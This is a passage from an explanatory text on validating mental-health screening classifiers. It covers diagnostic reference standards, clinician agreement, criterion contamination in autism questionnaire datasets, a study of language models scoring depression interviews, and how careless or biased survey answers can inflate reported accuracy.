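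Researchers long treated these interviews as interchangeable. Levis, McMillan and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of major depression diagnostic classification probability*, tested this on 46 studies of women who were pregnant or had recently given birth. At the same level of symptoms on the Edinburgh scale, the odds of a depression diagnosis were 3.72 times as high with the MINI as with the CIDI. That estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 11.43) because only three studies used the CIDI. But in an earlier analysis of 57 studies with different participants, the MINI also led to a depression diagnosis about twice as often as the CIDI.

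As a woman's symptom score rose, her odds of a diagnosis rose more slowly with the CIDI than with the SCID. Each extra point multiplied the ratio of CIDI odds to SCID odds by 0.88, so ten extra points would multiply it by about 0.28. Wu, Levis and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in *Probability of Major Depression Classification Based on the SCID, CIDI, and MINI*, which combined three analyses of this kind. In their overall comparison, the CIDI and the SCID did not clearly differ (Medical Xpress, 2021). Two studies using different interviews could therefore report the same amount of depression even if one counted more mild cases and the other more severe ones.

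Each study in these comparisons used only one type of interview, so the analysts compared different groups of people and adjusted for symptoms, age and country. Something else about the studies could still explain part of the difference. Giving both interviews to the same people would be a better test.

For anyone evaluating a questionnaire, the practical effect is large. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, pooled data on 44,503 people from 100 studies and calculated the accuracy of the usual PHQ-9 cut-off separately for each type of interview:

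| Reference standard | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-structured interview | 47 | 85% | 85% | 0.90 |
| MINI | 33 | 74% | 89% | 0.88 |
| Other fully structured interview | 20 | 64% | 88% | 0.84 |

Every row uses the same questionnaire and cut-off, but sensitivity can fall this far if the interviews diagnose different people. If the SCID diagnoses 100 people and the PHQ-9 flags 85 of them, sensitivity is 85%. It would drop to 64% if a scripted interview diagnosed 21 people who score below 10 in place of 21 of those 85. The cut-off with the highest combined sensitivity and specificity was 10 against semi-structured interviews and 8 against the other two kinds.

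A developer could use this, perhaps unintentionally, to make a new tool look better than it is. For example, 80% sensitivity against the SCID looks better than the PHQ-9's 64% against the CIDI, but it is worse than the PHQ-9's 85% against semi-structured interviews like the SCID. Sensitivity also varies widely around these averages. *The validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire for screening depression* reports that, among 676 clinic patients in South Africa, the usual cut-off caught only 41.6% of those the SCID identified as depressed. A fair comparison therefore requires testing both questionnaires against the same interview in the same people.

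The reviewer should also ask who gave the interview. Of the 28 SCID studies in the analysis of pregnant women and new mothers, only 17 reported that clinically trained professionals conducted the interviews. A SCID depends on the interviewer's judgement, so a research assistant with a weekend's training probably isn't giving it as its designers intended.

### How often do two clinicians agree?

The DSM-5 field trials give reason for caution about clinical diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports that, at 11 academic centres, two randomly assigned clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. They interviewed as they normally would, then completed a computerised checklist of criteria.

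Kappa for major depression was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 in San Antonio to 0.42 at UCLA. In a clinic where each clinician diagnoses depression in 30% of patients, a kappa of 0.28 means that a second clinician confirms only about half of the first one's diagnoses. A second clinician who guessed at the same rate would confirm 30%. Kappa was lower for generalised anxiety disorder, at 0.20, but reached 0.67 for PTSD and 0.69 for autism in children. A clinician's diagnosis is therefore a more reliable reference for an autism classifier than for a depression classifier.

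*The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* recounts how critics focused on the depression figure from the DSM-5 trials. The trials' defenders reasonably reply that the test was unusually hard. Earlier trials often used carefully selected patients, and some had a second clinician rate a video of the first interview, so the patient couldn't give different answers. The DSM-5 trials included patients who had several disorders at once. If one clinician diagnosed PTSD and depression while another attributed all the symptoms to PTSD, they disagreed about depression even though they agreed about PTSD.

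Using a standard interview seems to improve agreement. *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* summarises earlier research in which repeat SCID interviews typically gave kappas of 0.56 to 0.78, with 0.69 for depressive disorders. In *Navigating young minds*, a study of the Greek version of a semi-structured interview for children, agreement between raters on major depression was 0.84, but this came from only 18 interviews. The 0.28 figure therefore applies to ordinary clinical interviews and would be too low for a well-run SCID study. Such low agreement in ordinary interviews is a good reason not to accept "diagnosed by a psychiatrist" as a description of the reference standard.

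A best-estimate diagnosis addresses some of this disagreement by giving clinicians more information. Two or more of them study a full interview, the medical records, a relative's account and, ideally, how the person did over the following months. Each reaches a diagnosis alone, and then they discuss any differences. Follow-up is especially useful for depression because a later manic episode would change the diagnosis to bipolar disorder, and clinicians may be unable to predict that episode from a single interview.

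Agreement with such a panel is the best evidence that a tool detects what experienced clinicians mean by depression. It can't show that the diagnostic category is sound, so it doesn't answer Borsboom's objection about whether the attribute exists. But a tool that matched a good panel would be good enough for most practical purposes.

### What a perfect classifier would score

Every reference on the list makes mistakes, and developers normally count each one against the classifier. Suppose 200 people in a sample of 1,000 are truly depressed, and the reference has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%:

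| | Reference says depressed | Reference says not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly depressed | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not depressed | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Now suppose a perfect classifier flags exactly the 200 people in the top row. It flags 160 of the 200 people the reference labels depressed, so its apparent sensitivity is 80%. It matches the reference on 760 of the 800 people the reference labels not depressed, so its apparent specificity is 95%. Its apparent accuracy is 92%, even though all its classifications are correct.

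The classifier's scores equal the reference's sensitivity and specificity only because the reference makes 40 errors of each kind. In general, a perfect classifier's apparent sensitivity equals the reference's positive predictive value. If only 100 of the 1,000 people were depressed, the same reference would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 45, so the perfect classifier would have an apparent sensitivity of 80/125, or 64%.

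The result is worse with the PHQ-9 as the reference. If 12% of 1,000 people are depressed, a PHQ-9 with 85% sensitivity and specificity would flag 102 of the 120 depressed people and 132 of the other 880. A perfect classifier would seem to catch only 102 of those 234 "cases", or 44%, and its developers would probably abandon it.

### When the tool and the reference make the same mistakes

An imperfect reference can make the classifier look worse than it is, but when the two tend to be wrong about the same people, it makes the classifier look better than it is. A man who is ashamed of his low mood may deny it both on a web page and to a CIDI interviewer. Someone with chronic pain may report poor sleep and exhaustion to both without being depressed.

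The next table uses the same 1,000 people and reference. The last three classifiers are equally accurate, each missing 40 depressed people and wrongly flagging 40 others. They differ only in how many of these errors they share with the reference.

| Classifier | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 80% | 95% |
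| Errors unrelated to the reference's | 80% | 95% | 65% | 91% |
| Shares 30 of 40 errors of each kind | 80% | 95% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Shares every error | 80% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The third classifier misses a fifth of all depressed people, yet it appears to perform better than the perfect one. The reference classifies 200 people as depressed, and the third classifier flags 180 of them, or 90%. Those 180 consist of 150 depressed people whom both correctly identify and 30 healthy people whom both wrongly flag.

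In this example, any classifier that scores much above 92% accuracy must be reproducing some of the reference's errors. This risk is greater when the classifier and the reference are both self-report questionnaires, and greatest when developers compute the labels from the classifier's own items.

### Correcting for an unreliable reference

Psychologists have a standard formula for the effect of random error on a correlation, which they call attenuation:

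observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the tool × reliability of the reference)

In the invented multitrait-multimethod results above, the tool correlated 0.45 with interview-rated depression, and the two measures had reliabilities of 0.88 and 0.85. Dividing 0.45 by √(0.88 × 0.85) gives an estimated true correlation of 0.52.

The formula also limits how well any tool can correlate with a clinical diagnosis. A kappa of the kind used in the field trials can serve as the reliability of a yes-or-no diagnosis. With a kappa of 0.28, even a flawless tool would correlate only √0.28, or 0.53, with one ordinary clinical diagnosis. With the kappa of 0.69 found for the SCID, the maximum correlation would be 0.83.

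Weak results are therefore hard to interpret on their own. *DeepGAM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested depression classifiers on 1,024 heart patients, using a highly structured interview given by trained research assistants as the reference. The best AUC was 0.600. Errors in the interview may have lowered it a little, but the inputs were mostly data such as blood tests, lifestyle and medical history, which probably carry little information about mood.

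A developer could abuse the correction by using the field-trial reliability of 0.28 instead of 0.85, which would raise the same correlation of 0.45 to 0.91. The reliability has to come from the interviews in the study itself, and the developer should also report the uncorrected correlation. The formula also assumes that the tool's errors are unrelated to the reference's. If both are wrong about the man who hides his low mood, the observed correlation is already too high, and the correction raises it further.

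### Getting a better reference

Repeating the interview is the simplest improvement. If k clinicians interview each person and the researcher averages their verdicts, the reliability becomes:

k × κ / (1 + (k − 1) × κ)

If a single interview has a kappa of 0.28, combining two raises it to 0.44 and combining four raises it to 0.61. If a single interview has a kappa of 0.69, combining two raises it to 0.82. By this measure, one good SCID is more reliable than four ordinary interviews combined. The formula assumes that the clinicians err independently and that the person's condition stays the same between interviews, so the interviews should be days apart, not months. Repeating the interview does not correct errors that every clinician makes. For example, a patient who conceals suicidal thoughts from the first interviewer may well conceal them from the others.

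An expert panel can catch some of those errors because it can consult records and relatives. This only works if the members form their judgements separately. If a senior psychiatrist speaks first and the others defer, the panel has only one opinion. The members also shouldn't see the tool's result. Even then, they may all miss the same things because of their shared training.

Latent class models treat true depression as a hidden yes-or-no category and estimate it from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect measures, none of which has to be the gold standard. Two measures are too few, because the data give three independent numbers and there are five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. Three measures give seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate them.

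A basic latent class model works only if the measures err independently among people with the same true state. Combining the example tool, the PHQ-9 and a SCID would probably violate that assumption, because the first two are self-report questionnaires. Their related errors would make them agree more often, so the model would tend to overestimate their accuracy and count the SCID's disagreements with them as errors. Analysts can allow for related errors, but this adds unknowns, so they need more measures or outside assumptions. The hidden category is also just whatever best explains the agreement between the measures, which could be general distress. A latent class model is useful for checking how far the results depend on treating the interview as correct, but it is a poor substitute for the interview.

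For the example tool, a sensible reference would be SCID-5 interviews by trained clinicians, with a second clinician re-interviewing some people within a few days. Money for a panel would be best spent on the people the two clinicians disagree about, plus a random sample of the rest, since clinicians can agree and both be wrong.

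## Were the labels made from the same answers the classifier reads?

A classifier and its reference can share every mistake if someone calculated the labels from the very answers that the classifier reads. Psychologists use the term criterion contamination for any overlap between the information behind a prediction and the information behind the label. The overlap can be slight, as when a clinician glances at a patient's questionnaire before deciding on a diagnosis. In the extreme case there is no clinician at all, and the label is a formula:

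y = g(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

In the formula y = g(x₁, …, xₙ), x₁ to xₙ are a person's answers to n items, g is a scoring rule and y is the label. A classifier trained on such labels can reach 100% accuracy by learning g, which its developers could have looked up. Cross-validation does not reveal this problem, because g also produced the labels of the people held out for testing.

### Ten answers and a cut-off

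The clearest cases are some public autism datasets Fadi Thabtah of the University of Huddersfield collected with a phone app. The app offers the AQ-10, a ten-item autism screening questionnaire with versions for adults, adolescents and children, and the Q-CHAT-10, a similar questionnaire about toddlers. *Autism Screening Adult* (Thabtah, 2017) contains 704 adult records and lists the ten item scores as "features", the usual word for a classifier's inputs.

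Each record also has a yes-or-no entry for autism spectrum disorder (ASD). Thabtah and Peebles explain in *A New Machine Learning Model based on Induction of Rules* that the app filled this in automatically from the AQ-10 score, not from a diagnosis. Each answer counts as 0 or 1. Agreeing with "I often notice small sounds when others do not" scores 1, and so does disagreeing with "I find it easy to do more than one thing at once". A total above 6 produces the label "ASD".

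Their sample records illustrate the rule. A 26-year-old woman in the United States has item scores of 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, for a total of 6, and her label is "no". A 27-year-old man in Spain has scores of 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, for a total of 8, and his label is "yes".

Logistic regression can copy this rule exactly. It only has to give every item the same weight, c, and subtract 6.5 times that weight:

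log-odds of "ASD" = c × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀) − 6.5c

With c = 10, the woman's log-odds are −5, a probability of 0.7%, and the man's are +15, a probability of almost exactly 100%. Anyone with a total of 7 or more gets at least 99.3%. The model classifies everyone correctly just by adding up their answers.

This sum is harder for other algorithms to learn. Thabtah and Peebles built a classifier out of if-then rules, intended to replace handwritten scoring rules. Expressing "at least seven of these ten" with such rules takes 120 of them, one for every possible set of seven items, each with seven conditions. Their method is biased toward short lists of rules, so it could only approximate the cut-off. It misclassified just under 5.6% of the adults, fewer than any of the eight algorithms they compared it with.

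Thabtah and Peebles list better accuracy than ordinary scoring among their method's advantages. That is impossible on these data, because ordinary scoring produced the labels and so has an error rate of zero. Each of the new method's roughly 39 errors is a person it classified differently from ordinary scoring. Thabtah and Peebles had removed the total score from the inputs to avoid biased results, but they left in the ten numbers that add up to it.

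### An audit and a benchmark

Many researchers have trained classifiers on these datasets, often reporting accuracies above 95%. Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, audited the data with a procedure they call CLEAR-RD. They combined 1,054 toddler records with 6,075 records of older people and first compared the labels with the questionnaire scores.

All 728 toddlers who scored above 3 had the positive label, and none of the other 326 did. Among the older people, nobody who scored below 6 had the positive label, but neither did 1,076 of the 2,880 who scored 6 or more. Ben Ammar and Karamti conclude that the rule is only approximate for the AQ-10. However, they tested a cut-off of "6 or more", while the app's rule for adults is "more than 6", so anyone who scored exactly 6 would look like an exception. This may explain many of the 1,076. Several models classified every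 record correctly when given the score, which would be very unlikely if so many labels broke the rule at random.

The audit then trained models on three sets of inputs:

| Inputs | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| Total score, ten answers and background details | 1.000 |
| Ten answers and background details | 0.946 |
| Background details only | 0.766 |

The background details were age, sex, jaundice at birth and family history of autism. None of them goes into the scoring rule, but 0.766 still isn't a reliable measure of how well they predict autism, because part of it comes from combining the two datasets. About 69% of the toddlers had the positive label, compared with about 30% of the older people, so a model can do better than chance using only whether someone is a toddler. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A rule that flagged every toddler and nobody else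 would have a sensitivity of 29% and a specificity of 93%, and therefore an AUC of 0.61.

When the auditors removed age from the inputs, the AUC fell to 0.536, close to chance. It was 0.615 among the toddlers alone and 0.733 among the older people alone. These figures measure how well background details predict a positive screening result. No clinician diagnosed the people in either dataset for the study, so an AUC of 0.766 doesn't measure how well those details predict a diagnosis.

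*ASD-Bench* (Singh, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 4,068 AQ-10 records from the same app. On adults, ten models had a perfect AUC and a perfect F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. Plain logistic regression was among the ten, while a random forest had an F1 of 0.961. We would expect logistic regression to do better if the label is a sum, because it adds up weighted answers, and a sum is harder to express with a random forest's branching rules.

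Other results on the adults fit the same explanation. One neural network's predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of about 0.0000002, which is too small to be believable for a psychological prediction. The models also relied on all ten items almost equally, with importance ratings between 0.62 and 0.72. Labels based on an unweighted sum of the items would produce this pattern whatever the items were about, though Singh and colleagues interpret it as a sign that autism in adults has many facets.

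They attribute the perfect scores to a small test set of 148 adults with little variety, and they warn that the labels come from a questionnaire. The scoring rule is a simpler explanation, because a model can reproduce the labels by adding up ten numbers. They still recommend a particular neural network for adults in "controlled" settings, where it would do the same addition.

The models did worse on younger people, with a best F1 of 0.915 for children and 0.837 for adolescents. Singh and colleagues suggest that adolescents may have learned to mask their social difficulties. Masking could change the answers without making their sum harder to calculate. Logistic regression had an AUC of about 0.88 for children, so the children's labels can't be a simple cut-off on the sum of the ten recorded answers. Perhaps one of the benchmark's two sources records some items in reverse. A reviewer would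 want to settle that before drawing conclusions about adolescence.

The benchmark's item descriptions also need checking. The benchmark describes item 5 as noticing patterns, but Thabtah and Peebles give the adult item as finding it easy to "read between the lines". Any explanation of why item 5 matters depends on which description is right.

### Testing against real diagnoses

In *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses*, Sollis, Wall and Washington (2025) ran a fairer test with the toddler data. They trained one model on the same 1,054 toddlers, whom they describe as a New Zealand sample, and another on 506 toddlers from Saudi Arabia. The training labels for both models came from the Q-CHAT-10 score. They then reduced each model to four items and tested it on 252 Polish toddlers. Clinicians had diagnosed 135 of these children with autism, using a standard play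 observation, a parent interview and their own judgement. The other 117 were developing typically.

| Training data | AUC against the other country's questionnaire labels | AUC against Polish diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The New Zealand model's sensitivity fell from 91% to 79% and its specificity from 91% to 80%. These figures are still useful, so the models had learned something about autism from the questionnaire labels. The drop can't all be attributed to the change of label, because the country and the method of recruitment changed too, and with 252 children the AUCs are imprecise. A four-item model trained directly on the Polish diagnoses had an AUC of 0.91 in cross-validation, which suggests that clinical labels help a little. The comparison with typically developing children was also fairly easy. Sollis and colleagues recommend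 using all ten items until someone has validated a shorter version locally on clinically diagnosed children.

A model that has only learned a questionnaire's scoring rule is only as accurate as the questionnaire, which can be quite inaccurate. *Investigating the Predictive Validity of the Quantitative Checklist for Autism in Toddlers* (Schaubroeck, Demurie and colleagues, 2024) followed 331 younger siblings of autistic children in four European countries. Parents completed the full 25-item Q-CHAT when the children were 14 and 24 months old. At 36 months, clinicians and researchers agreed on a best-estimate diagnosis, the strongest kind of reference standard, and diagnosed 85 children with autism.

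| Q-CHAT result compared with diagnosis at 36 months | At 14 months | At 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children above the cut-off | 21 of 66 | 22 of 72 |
| Other children below the cut-off | 164 of 202 | 199 of 210 |
| Kappa | 0.135 | 0.308 |

By the usual rules of thumb, the agreement is "slight" at 14 months and "fair" at 24 months. If a developer had labelled these children by their Q-CHAT result at 24 months and trained a classifier that reproduced every label, the developer could advertise 100% accuracy even though the classifier would have missed 50 of the 72 children who turned out to be autistic.

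This was a hard test for the questionnaire because many signs of autism aren't visible at 14 months, and parents of an autistic child may judge a younger sibling by comparison with the older one. The ten-item version, the Q-CHAT-10, has done better in some samples. Schaubroeck and colleagues cite a study of siblings in which it had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 65% at 24 months, and Ben Ammar and Karamti give roughly 91% and 89% for its original validation. A classifier that reproduced the Q-CHAT-10's results perfectly would therefore detect autism with an accuracy between those two results, depending on the children.

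The sibling study may itself be partly contaminated. The researchers who observed the children didn't know their Q-CHAT scores, but the diagnosing team could use screening questionnaires that parents had completed. If those included the Q-CHAT, the true agreement is probably even lower than the kappas.

### The same people, interviewed twice

The autism studies can't show how much contamination adds to a result, because the people changed along with the labels. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) kept the people the same in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*. They studied large language models that read interview responses, but the same problem affects questionnaires. In several earlier studies, a model read people's replies to questions about depression and predicted their scores on the same or very similar questions. Li and colleagues call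 this a mirror evaluation. They cite correlations of 0.70 and 0.73 from such studies, compared with 0.37 for a model that predicted depression scores from Facebook posts.

The participants were 110 people recruited on a university campus. Each filled in a set of questionnaires, including the PHQ-9, and then had two interviews in a row. The first covered the person's life history, with 31 broad questions about education and work, relationships, daily habits, health, and coping. The second consisted of ten yes-or-no questions about depression in the past two weeks, adapted from the MINI. The score to predict was the number of symptoms recorded in the second interview.

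GPT-4 Turbo and two other models then read the transcripts. For each of the ten questions, a model had to look for evidence of the symptom in the past two weeks and answer yes or no, with "no" as the answer if the person hadn't mentioned it. The researchers added up the yeses and compared them with the interview score. They also gave the models the nine PHQ-9 items and compared the predicted severity with what participants had reported on the PHQ-9 itself. The correlations were:

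| Model | Diagnostic interview → interview score | Life history → interview score | Diagnostic interview → PHQ-9 | Life history → PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The fall from 0.90 to 0.57 doesn't by itself show contamination. The life-history interview asked everyone about sleep and appetite but hardly ever about guilt or thoughts of death, so the models had less relevant information. The stronger evidence is that GPT-4 Turbo's predictions agreed about equally well with the PHQ-9 whichever interview it was given. The PHQ-9 covers nearly the same symptoms as the diagnostic interview, over the same two weeks, so if that interview had given the model a much better picture of how depressed each person was, agreement with the PHQ-9 should have improved too.

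The interview score correlated only 0.58 with the PHQ-9, so a model that reproduced the interview score would be unlikely to do much better than 0.53. The 0.90 mainly shows that GPT-4 Turbo and the interviewer scored the same replies similarly. Li and colleagues therefore treat it as a measure of reliability, like the agreement between two people scoring one interview, and treat the 0.57 as evidence of validity. This fits Campbell and Fiske's scale, on which validity requires agreement between different methods.

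Li and colleagues write that the mirror condition's advantage "collapses" on the PHQ-9, which is slightly too strong. Their rank correlations, which depend only on the order of people's scores, were 0.06 to 0.11 higher with the diagnostic interview for all three models. With 110 people, differences of that size could be chance, but they might also mean that direct questions about symptoms reveal a little more. Either way, the advantage is far smaller than the gap of about 0.3 on the interview score.

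The experiment has other limits. The participants had a mean age of 20 and were mostly well, with an average of 1.8 symptoms out of ten and nobody above eight, so the results could differ in a clinic. The diagnostic interview was short and had only moderate internal consistency (0.66), which limits how well any independent measure could predict its total. The PHQ-9 is a separate measure, but it still relies on what the same person chose to report on the same day.

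The life-history predictions were also much better for totals than for individual symptoms. When GPT-4 Turbo reported a symptom from the life history, the interviewer had recorded that symptom only 37% of the time. A common mistake was treating past distress as current, which also affects the example tool's labels.

### When predicting a total is legitimate

Predicting a questionnaire's total from some of its own items is a sensible way to shorten it. *Machine learning-driven development of a stratified CES-D screening system* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with the CES-D, a 20-item depression scale on which 16 or more counts as a positive screen. Using answers from 179,877 Chinese children and adolescents aged 9 to 18, an algorithm repeatedly dropped the item that contributed least to predicting the total. The last four items left predicted who would score 16 or more with an AUC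 of 0.982, a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 92.6%. Nine items explained 95.7% of the variance in the total.

Some of that 95.7% is guaranteed because the nine items are part of the total. If all 20 items varied equally and were uncorrelated, any nine would still explain 9/20, or 45%, of the variance in the total. The rest of the 95.7% shows that the items overlap heavily, which is a good reason to drop some of them.

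The short form also performed well in other samples, including adults over 65, with AUCs between 0.975 and 0.983, but the reference in every sample was the CES-D itself. The analysis included no diagnostic interviews, although Xu and colleagues describe the four items as having "outstanding diagnostic performance". They showed that a set of short questionnaires can stand in for a longer one.

The short form's sensitivity of 94.5% and specificity of 92.6% measure its agreement with the full CES-D, so how well it detects depression also depends on how well the full scale does. Suppose the full scale has a sensitivity and specificity of 85% against an interview, and that the short form's disagreements with the full scale are unrelated to who is depressed. Of every 100 depressed people, the full scale flags 85, and the short form flags 94.5% of those, about 80. It also flags 7.4% of the 15 that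 the full scale misses, about one more. Its sensitivity for depression is therefore about 81%, not 94.5%, and by the same reasoning its specificity is about 80%, not 92.6%.

A short form could be better than the full scale if the items it dropped were bad ones. A study like this can't detect that, because it counts every disagreement with the full scale as an error. It can support, at most, the claim that the short form is nearly as valid as the full scale, however valid that is.

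Everyone answered all 20 items, and the researchers took the short form's answers from the same sitting. If a child misread "I feel sad", the mistake went into both scores and made them agree. Children might also answer four questions on their own differently from the same four spread among twenty. To check, researchers could give the short form and the full scale a few days apart, in random order.

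Sollis and colleagues use the same defence for their four-item autism models, and it is reasonable there too. It doesn't apply to a classifier that reads all ten AQ-10 items, because the person still has to answer all ten questions.

### The example tool's labels

The example tool's developers didn't calculate its labels from the 20 answers. They took them from what people said about their own diagnoses, so there is no scoring rule for the forest to rediscover, and the 94% is not an artefact of that kind. The labels aren't independent either. They belong in the fourth row of this table:

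| Where the label comes from | What high accuracy shows |
|---|---|
| A cut-off on the same items | The algorithm can reproduce the scoring rule |
| A cut-off on a longer scale that includes the items | The short form can replace the long one |
| A clinician who has seen the answers | The tool agrees with a judgement it may have influenced |
| The person's own report of a past diagnosis | People's answers are consistent with how they describe their history |
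| An interviewer who hasn't seen the answers | The tool agrees with a separate assessment |

The same person supplied both the label and the answers. Someone who thinks of themselves as depressed will tend to report the diagnosis and also choose more severe answers, even after recovering. Any overlap with a questionnaire the person's doctor once used is probably weaker, because the person answered it months or years ago and their symptoms may have changed since.

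The items themselves could be a bigger problem. Answers to items such as "I have taken medication for my mood" or "I have seen a therapist" would come close to revealing the label. A reviewer should get the full list of items and have the developers retrain the forest without any that refer to diagnosis or treatment. If accuracy then fell from 94% to 80%, a good part of the original figure would have come from people reporting their medical history both in the questionnaire items and in the label.

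The clinical interviews proposed for the example tool would avoid most of this if the interviewers see neither the 20 answers nor the tool's classification. Kroenke and colleagues took that precaution with the PHQ-9. The interviews will still cover sleep, mood and appetite, as the questionnaire does, but this overlap doesn't contaminate the labels, because the person answers afresh and a clinician judges the replies. The study protocol should specify who holds the questionnaire data until the last interview is over, and the interviewers should get only a name and an appointment time.

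## Could the classifier be detecting how people answer surveys?

Blind interviews would make the labels independent of the answers, but the answers can still contain survey artefacts. These are patterns that come from how someone ran the survey or filled it in, rather than from the construct. An artefact that affects everyone equally mostly adds noise, but one that is more common among people with one label can help the algorithm predict that label.

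### Careless answers

People who click through a depression questionnaire without reading it tend to raise the average score, though many researchers have assumed they only make results noisier. Most people have few symptoms and score near zero, so someone who answers at random usually scores higher than someone who reads the questions.

Suppose 1,000 people fill in a nine-item scale with answers from 0 to 3, and the developers label everyone with a total of 10 or more "depressed". Suppose also that 100 of these people answer at random. Their totals average 13.5, with a standard deviation of about 3.4, so about 88 of them reach the cut-off, along with 45 of the 900 people who answer carefully.

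The developers then train a classifier on a different set of questions from the same sitting. Suppose these questions carry no information about depression, but random answers to them are easy to spot, because nobody who reads the questions claims both to fall asleep at once and to lie awake for hours. The classifier learns to flag the careless people and nobody else:

| | Labelled depressed | Labelled not depressed | Total |
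|---|---|---|---|
| Careless (flagged) | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Careful (cleared) | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 133 | 867 | 1,000 |

The classifier's sensitivity is 66% (88/133) and its specificity is 98.6% (855/867). Its accuracy is 94.3%, about what the example tool's developers advertise. But suppose the 45 careful people who passed are the only depressed ones among the 900, and that depression is just as common among the careless. Then 50 people are depressed, and the classifier has found five of them. Cross-validation wouldn't reveal this, because every group the developers hold out includes careless people.

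Something similar happens in real data. Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023) recruited 386 people from two online labour markets, MTurk and Prolific, for *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*. Participants answered symptom questionnaires and then played a game in which they had to learn which of three options gave the best rewards. Each questionnaire contained an infrequency item, a statement that almost nobody who reads it would agree with, such as having competed in the 1917 Olympics. 22% of participants agreed with at least one of these items, but only 7% did no better than chance in the game.

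The people who failed averaged 10.7 on a seven-item depression scale, compared with 4.8 for everyone else. Random answers would average 10.5. Excluding the people who failed cut the share of participants above the scale's clinical cut-off from 17.4% to 9.3%.

Before any exclusions, depression scores correlated with many measures of how people played the game. Removing the worst players barely changed these correlations, but removing those who failed an infrequency item eliminated them. Removing the same number of people at random had much less effect, so the smaller sample doesn't explain the change. Larger samples also made false findings more likely unless careless people were rare, because the bias from careless answers doesn't average out as random noise does.

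In a second sample of 393 people, who played a different game and answered different questionnaires, 14% failed an infrequency item. As before, excluding them removed the spurious correlations, but this time excluding people who played the game poorly did too.

Nobody knows for certain who was careless in these samples. Among the people who failed, answers to the depression scale had an internal consistency of 0.88, whereas random answers would give one near zero. They tended to choose options on the right-hand side of the page, which was the severe end of that scale. Real carelessness is therefore less random than in the worked example, and a classifier may be more likely to misclassify it as illness.

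Even a few careless respondents can distort a survey's results. King, Kim and McCabe (2018), in *Random responses inflate statistical estimates in heavily skewed addictions data*, ran simulations and replaced some real answers in Add Health, a large American study of adolescents, with random ones. When the data were heavily skewed, with most people at the low end, 2.5% random answers were enough to inflate correlations. Uniformly random answers weakened correlations only when the data weren't skewed, which is the effect researchers would traditionally expect. Severtson, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Rates of Abuse for Opioids with Low Dispensing are Overestimated*, studied surveys at drug treatment centres. Fewer than 3% looked careless, but those surveys inflated the estimated abuse of every group of opioids, most of all the rarely used ones.

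In the example tool, carelessness is probably associated with the label "not depressed" instead, because the panellists carry that label and are more likely to rush. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 panellists and 30 of the 1,000 group members answered at random. A forest that classified every careless person as "not depressed" and everyone else as "depressed" would be right only 56% of the time, so carelessness alone can't explain the 94%. But in a clinic, the forest might still classify a depressed patient as "not depressed" because they were too exhausted to concentrate on the questions.

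### Habitual agreement, exaggeration and concealment

Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of content, which psychologists call acquiescence. Others favour the ends of any scale. If agreeing with each of the example tool's 20 items points towards depression, people who agree with everything will look depressed. The usual remedy is to word half the items the other way round ("I feel that I am useful and needed"), so that habitual agreement raises some item scores and lowers others.

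*Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health* (Sarna, Dar and Mazor, 2026) compared scales with and without reversed items in 195 people recruited online. The researchers measured acquiescence with 14 neutral statements, including one about how many breeds of cat exist. On a scale for obsessive-compulsive disorder with no reversed items, scores correlated 0.27 with acquiescence, and careless people averaged 30.2 compared with 17.6 for attentive people. On a depression scale with half its items reversed, the correlation was −0.02 and the two groups averaged 41.1 and 40.6.

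Reversed items protect a total score only if someone fixes the scoring in advance, because an algorithm that chooses its own weights can undo the reversal. Sarna and colleagues also examined item weights from an earlier factor analysis, a method that groups items by how people's answers go together. On the dimension called "compulsive behavior and intrusive thought", the reversed items had, on average, weights of the opposite sign to the ordinary items, so people who agreed with everything tended to score high. A random forest could also pick out these people by checking whether someone agreed with both "I sleep well" and "I lie awake at night".

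*Metacognitive biases in mental health are not explained away*, a published reply to Sarna and colleagues, argues that they overstate their case. It reports that symptoms remain linked to people's confidence in their own decisions after controlling for inattention and acquiescence, and that newer samples contain less of both. The reply disputes how much of this link answering habits explain, but it accepts that they can distort such results, which is reason enough to check for them in a classifier.

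Someone who wants treatment or a disability payment may deliberately overstate symptoms, and a job applicant may deliberately hide them. Survey researchers sometimes catch exaggeration by asking about things that don't exist. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* describes work from the 1970s in which 4% of people reported using a fictitious drug. These people were also much more likely to report using real ones. In a later Norwegian school survey of nearly 12,000 pupils, those who claimed to use the invented drug "Zetacyclin" also reported unusually heavy use of heroin and LSD.

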